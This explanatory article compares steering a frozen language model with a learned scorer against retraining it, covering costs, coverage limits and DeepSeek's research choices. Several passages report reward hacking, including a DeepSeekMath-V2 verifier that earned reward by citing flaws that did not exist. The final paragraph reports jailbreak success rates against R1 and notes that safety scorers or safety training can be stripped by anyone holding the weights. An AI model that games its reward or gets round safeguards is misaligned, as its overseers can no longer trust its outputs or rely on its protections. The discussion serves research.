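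The generators were GPT-2 models that had learned this shortcut from 200,000 graphs. Each method then trained on another 200,000 graphs. Q-sharp and the expected-reward rule both reached close to 100% accuracy on new graphs. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, and RPO, a variant of DPO, did no better than the shortcut. DPO lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths, and its accuracy fell to zero on two of the three kinds of graph.

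A shortage of correct samples can't explain these failures. The generator already wrote the correct path between a fifth and a half of the time, so REINFORCE had plenty of successes to learn from. Zhou and colleagues suspect that shortcuts are hard for a network to unlearn. A scorer avoids that problem because it has a different task, telling good first steps from bad ones.

The puzzle is very artificial, though, because only one choice matters and the training data labels that choice perfectly. With five paths, 20 unsteered attempts would include a correct one about 99% of the time, so best-of-20 with a reliable scorer would also solve it. Zhou and colleagues report only one learning rate for each method, and REINFORCE's was a tenth of the scorer's. The experiment shows that retraining can fail where guidance works, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with large models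 and ordinary tasks. In the comparisons on chat replies and summaries in earlier sections, neither approach was consistently better.

### One training bill or a charge on every query

Let $R$ be the cost of retraining, $S$ the cost of building a scorer, and $c$ the extra cost that guidance adds to each query. If both methods give equally good answers, retraining becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{R-S}{c}$$

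queries. For a rough estimate, take the arithmetic the generator needs to write one reply as the unit of cost. Training a network on a text takes about three times as much arithmetic as running it over the same text. Suppose that retraining uses a million sampled replies, each costing one unit to write and three to learn from, so $R$ is 4 million. Suppose also that a 1-billion-parameter scorer makes one training pass over a million of the generator's replies. For an 8-billion-parameter generator, $S$ is then about 1.4 million. The table shows the number of queries after which retraining is cheaper.

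| Method of guidance | 8B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token, scoring 20 candidates | 1.1 million | 10 million |
| Block by block, with 8 candidates | 330,000 | 420,000 |

In tokenwise guidance, the scorer adds 2.5 units per query when used with the 8B model but only 0.3 with the 70B model. Blockwise guidance gains little from a relatively small scorer, because the program writes eight blocks for every one it keeps.

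A busy chat service would pass all of these thresholds quickly, while a research group testing a few thousand problems would never reach them. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the scorer is trained for five passes over its data, as in Q-sharp and Value-Guided Search, the first figure falls from 1.1 million to 450,000. The amount of arithmetic is also an imperfect guide to running time, since hardware can process 20 candidates together almost as fast as one.

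Published estimates can understate how much computation the scorer needs. Wang and colleagues calculate that block scoring adds far less than 1% to the computation needed for generation, or 0.024% when the scorer and generator are the same size. But they count only one token per scoring call, and the scorer has to read the whole block. If every token is counted, the scorer's computation relative to the generator's is roughly the ratio of their sizes, which is about 100% for a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with a generator of the same size and 11% with a 14-billion-parameter generator. The added delay is smaller than these percentages suggest, because a network can read a block's tokens in parallel but must write them one at a time. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* does count the computation used by its scorers. They have an effective 8 billion parameters and the generator has 1.5 billion,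 so reading a solution takes over five times as much computation as writing it.

Generating the extra candidates usually takes more computation than scoring them. With 64 generations per problem, Value-Guided Search raised the 14-billion-parameter generator to 61.0% across four competitions, matching the 60.8% that DeepSeek-R1 achieved with one generation per problem. Based on Wang and colleagues' estimates, generation took about 24 times as much arithmetic with the guided system as with R1. R1 was retrained but is also a much larger model, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods, and R1 needs far more memory. Still, the result shows why Hariri and colleagues count generation and evaluation separately within one compute budget. Leaving out either one can make guidance seem to need much less computation than it does.

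Few measured running times are available. *FastGuide* (2026) reports that step-by-step guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-N and improved the best output's score by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points. Those tests used diffusion language models, so the ratio may not hold for autoregressive generators.

Retraining a large model can also take several times as much memory as running it, because training must store gradients and other records for the weights it changes. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that a group able to fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters may lack the resources to fine-tune one of 70 billion. A group without those resources can't retrain the larger model, however many queries it expects to run.

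A developer can also start with guidance and retrain later. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a way of amortising run-time computation, which means doing the work once in training instead of repeating it for each output. One version trains the generator on outputs that the scorer has selected, so that it learns to write them directly. This tends to preserve the variety of the selected outputs, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty may drop some kinds of correct solution.

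### What neither method can find

Guidance can't produce an output to which the generator gives zero probability, and in practice it also struggles to produce outputs that are possible but very unlikely. Suppose that the generator solves a problem once in a million attempts. If the scorer's values were exact, tokenwise guidance could still reach the solution in one pass, provided that no single token along the way was extremely unlikely. But the scorer has to be trained, and a hundred thousand roll-outs would probably contain no success for it to learn from, so it could succeed only by generalising from easier problems.

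Reinforcement learning on final answers has much the same difficulty. A common form samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. With groups of 16, about 1.6% of groups contain a success if the success rate per attempt is one in a thousand, and one in 62,500 if it is one in a million. In a controlled setting, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups. The required number can be computed before training, and it held across learning rates, optimisers and model sizes.

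Tests on mathematics problems often show the same limit. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the untrained model made 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. A good scorer could therefore have found correct solutions by selecting among those attempts. The paper adds that longer training can bring modest improvements in reasoning itself.

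*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that models often catch up with their retrained versions when both get many attempts, but warns against treating success over many attempts as coverage. One reason for caution is that a lucky guess counts as a success. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model given a thousand attempts could easily guess a correct answer by chance.

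Retraining can get past this limit in two ways that are mostly unavailable to guidance. First, the generator changes as it learns, so rare text can become common and lead to successes that were previously out of reach. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, the word "wait" was almost absent from the model's reasoning at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Collecting data in repeated rounds gives a scorer some of the same benefit by training it on better prefixes, but the frozen generator still has to propose the text.

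Retraining can also improve a generator with outside data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of retraining a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning instead on 800,000 samples produced with the much larger R1. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) uses reference solutions to prepare a generator before reinforcement learning. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, a generator prepared this way solved more problems than one prepared on its own successful solutions. A scorer can also learn from outside data, but this only helps it choose among the generator's proposals.

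So retraining isn't bound by the coverage limit when it introduces new solutions, and it can gradually raise the limit when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning may still fail to help if the starting model is weak. In DeepSeek's early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, and only larger models did.

### What DeepSeek gave up and what it brought back

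*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, lists tree search and process reward models (PRMs), which score individual reasoning steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. The company chose reinforcement learning instead. The paper gives three objections to PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM is open to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes further resources.

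For tree search, the company had the model mark its reasoning steps and used a value model to choose which ones to extend. It planned to train both models further on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the company limited the number of extensions at each point. This kept the search manageable but could keep it from finding better than mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and the company had difficulty training one that was precise enough.

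DeepSeek's objections are mainly about training, though people sometimes cite this account as evidence against guided decoding. In the same passages, DeepSeek accepts that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that tree search with an already trained value model can improve results at run time. But it couldn't use search to make the generator steadily better.

The case for making reinforcement learning the main investment rests on stronger results. GPT-4o does not write long reasoning, and a majority vote over 64 attempts raised its AIME 2024 score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. These are different models, and voting uses no scorer, so the comparison doesn't rule out larger gains from guidance. Voting also raised R1's score to 86.7%, which suggests run-time selection and retraining work well together.

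By November 2025, DeepSeek had returned to learned scorers for a different task, writing proofs, whose validity can't be judged from a final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in complete proofs and score each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model to check the criticisms and included its rating in the verifier's reward. They then used the verifier to reward a proof generator during training, and the generator also learned to assess its own proofs.

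At run time, the final model wrote 64 proofs of each hard problem and assessed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments per problem before any revision. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for US and Canadian undergraduates.

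This is only a partial reversal. DeepSeek brought back learned scorers and heavy selection at run time, but Shao and colleagues judge finished proofs and revise them instead of steering generation from prefixes. *DeepSearch* (2025) brings tree search into reinforcement learning, where the search improves the training data and doesn't have to be run for every query. DeepSeek's reports also don't show what other laboratories use internally.

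### What happens when the scorer is switched off

Steering a frozen generator is easier to adjust than retraining it. One Q-sharp scorer works at many steering strengths, and a developer can change the strength or the scorer between requests. Retraining usually needs another run for each new goal or strength, although a developer can keep several trained versions.

Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but it scored 46.6% on a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 58.6% for the model it started from. DeepSeek repaired this with further training, and the final R1 scored 83.3%. Guidance can also have side effects, such as longer or less fluent replies, but these effects stop when the scorer is turned off.

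Moving a scorer to a new generator can reduce its benefit, as the smaller gain from Value-Guided Search with its largest generator showed. Wang and colleagues expect to train new scorers on text from newer generators. They don't consider this a serious obstacle because it needs no human labels, but it does require new roll-outs and another training run. The improvements from retraining a generator also don't carry over to a new one unless the developer repeats the process or uses the old model's outputs as training data.

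Being easy to remove is a weakness when the scorer is there for safety, because anyone who can run the generator directly can leave the scorer out. DeepSeek's safety tests give an idea of how much protection can be lost, although they involve not guided decoding but a separate review system, which flags risky conversations and sends them to another model for judgement. Faced with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe replies 85.9% of the time without the system and 4.3% with it. The protection was crude, as the combined system refused 87.3% of those requests. People who download R1's weights do not get the review system automatically, and DeepSeek advises developers to add a comparable one. Someone with the weights can also undo safety training by training the model further, but that takes more work than leaving out a separate program.
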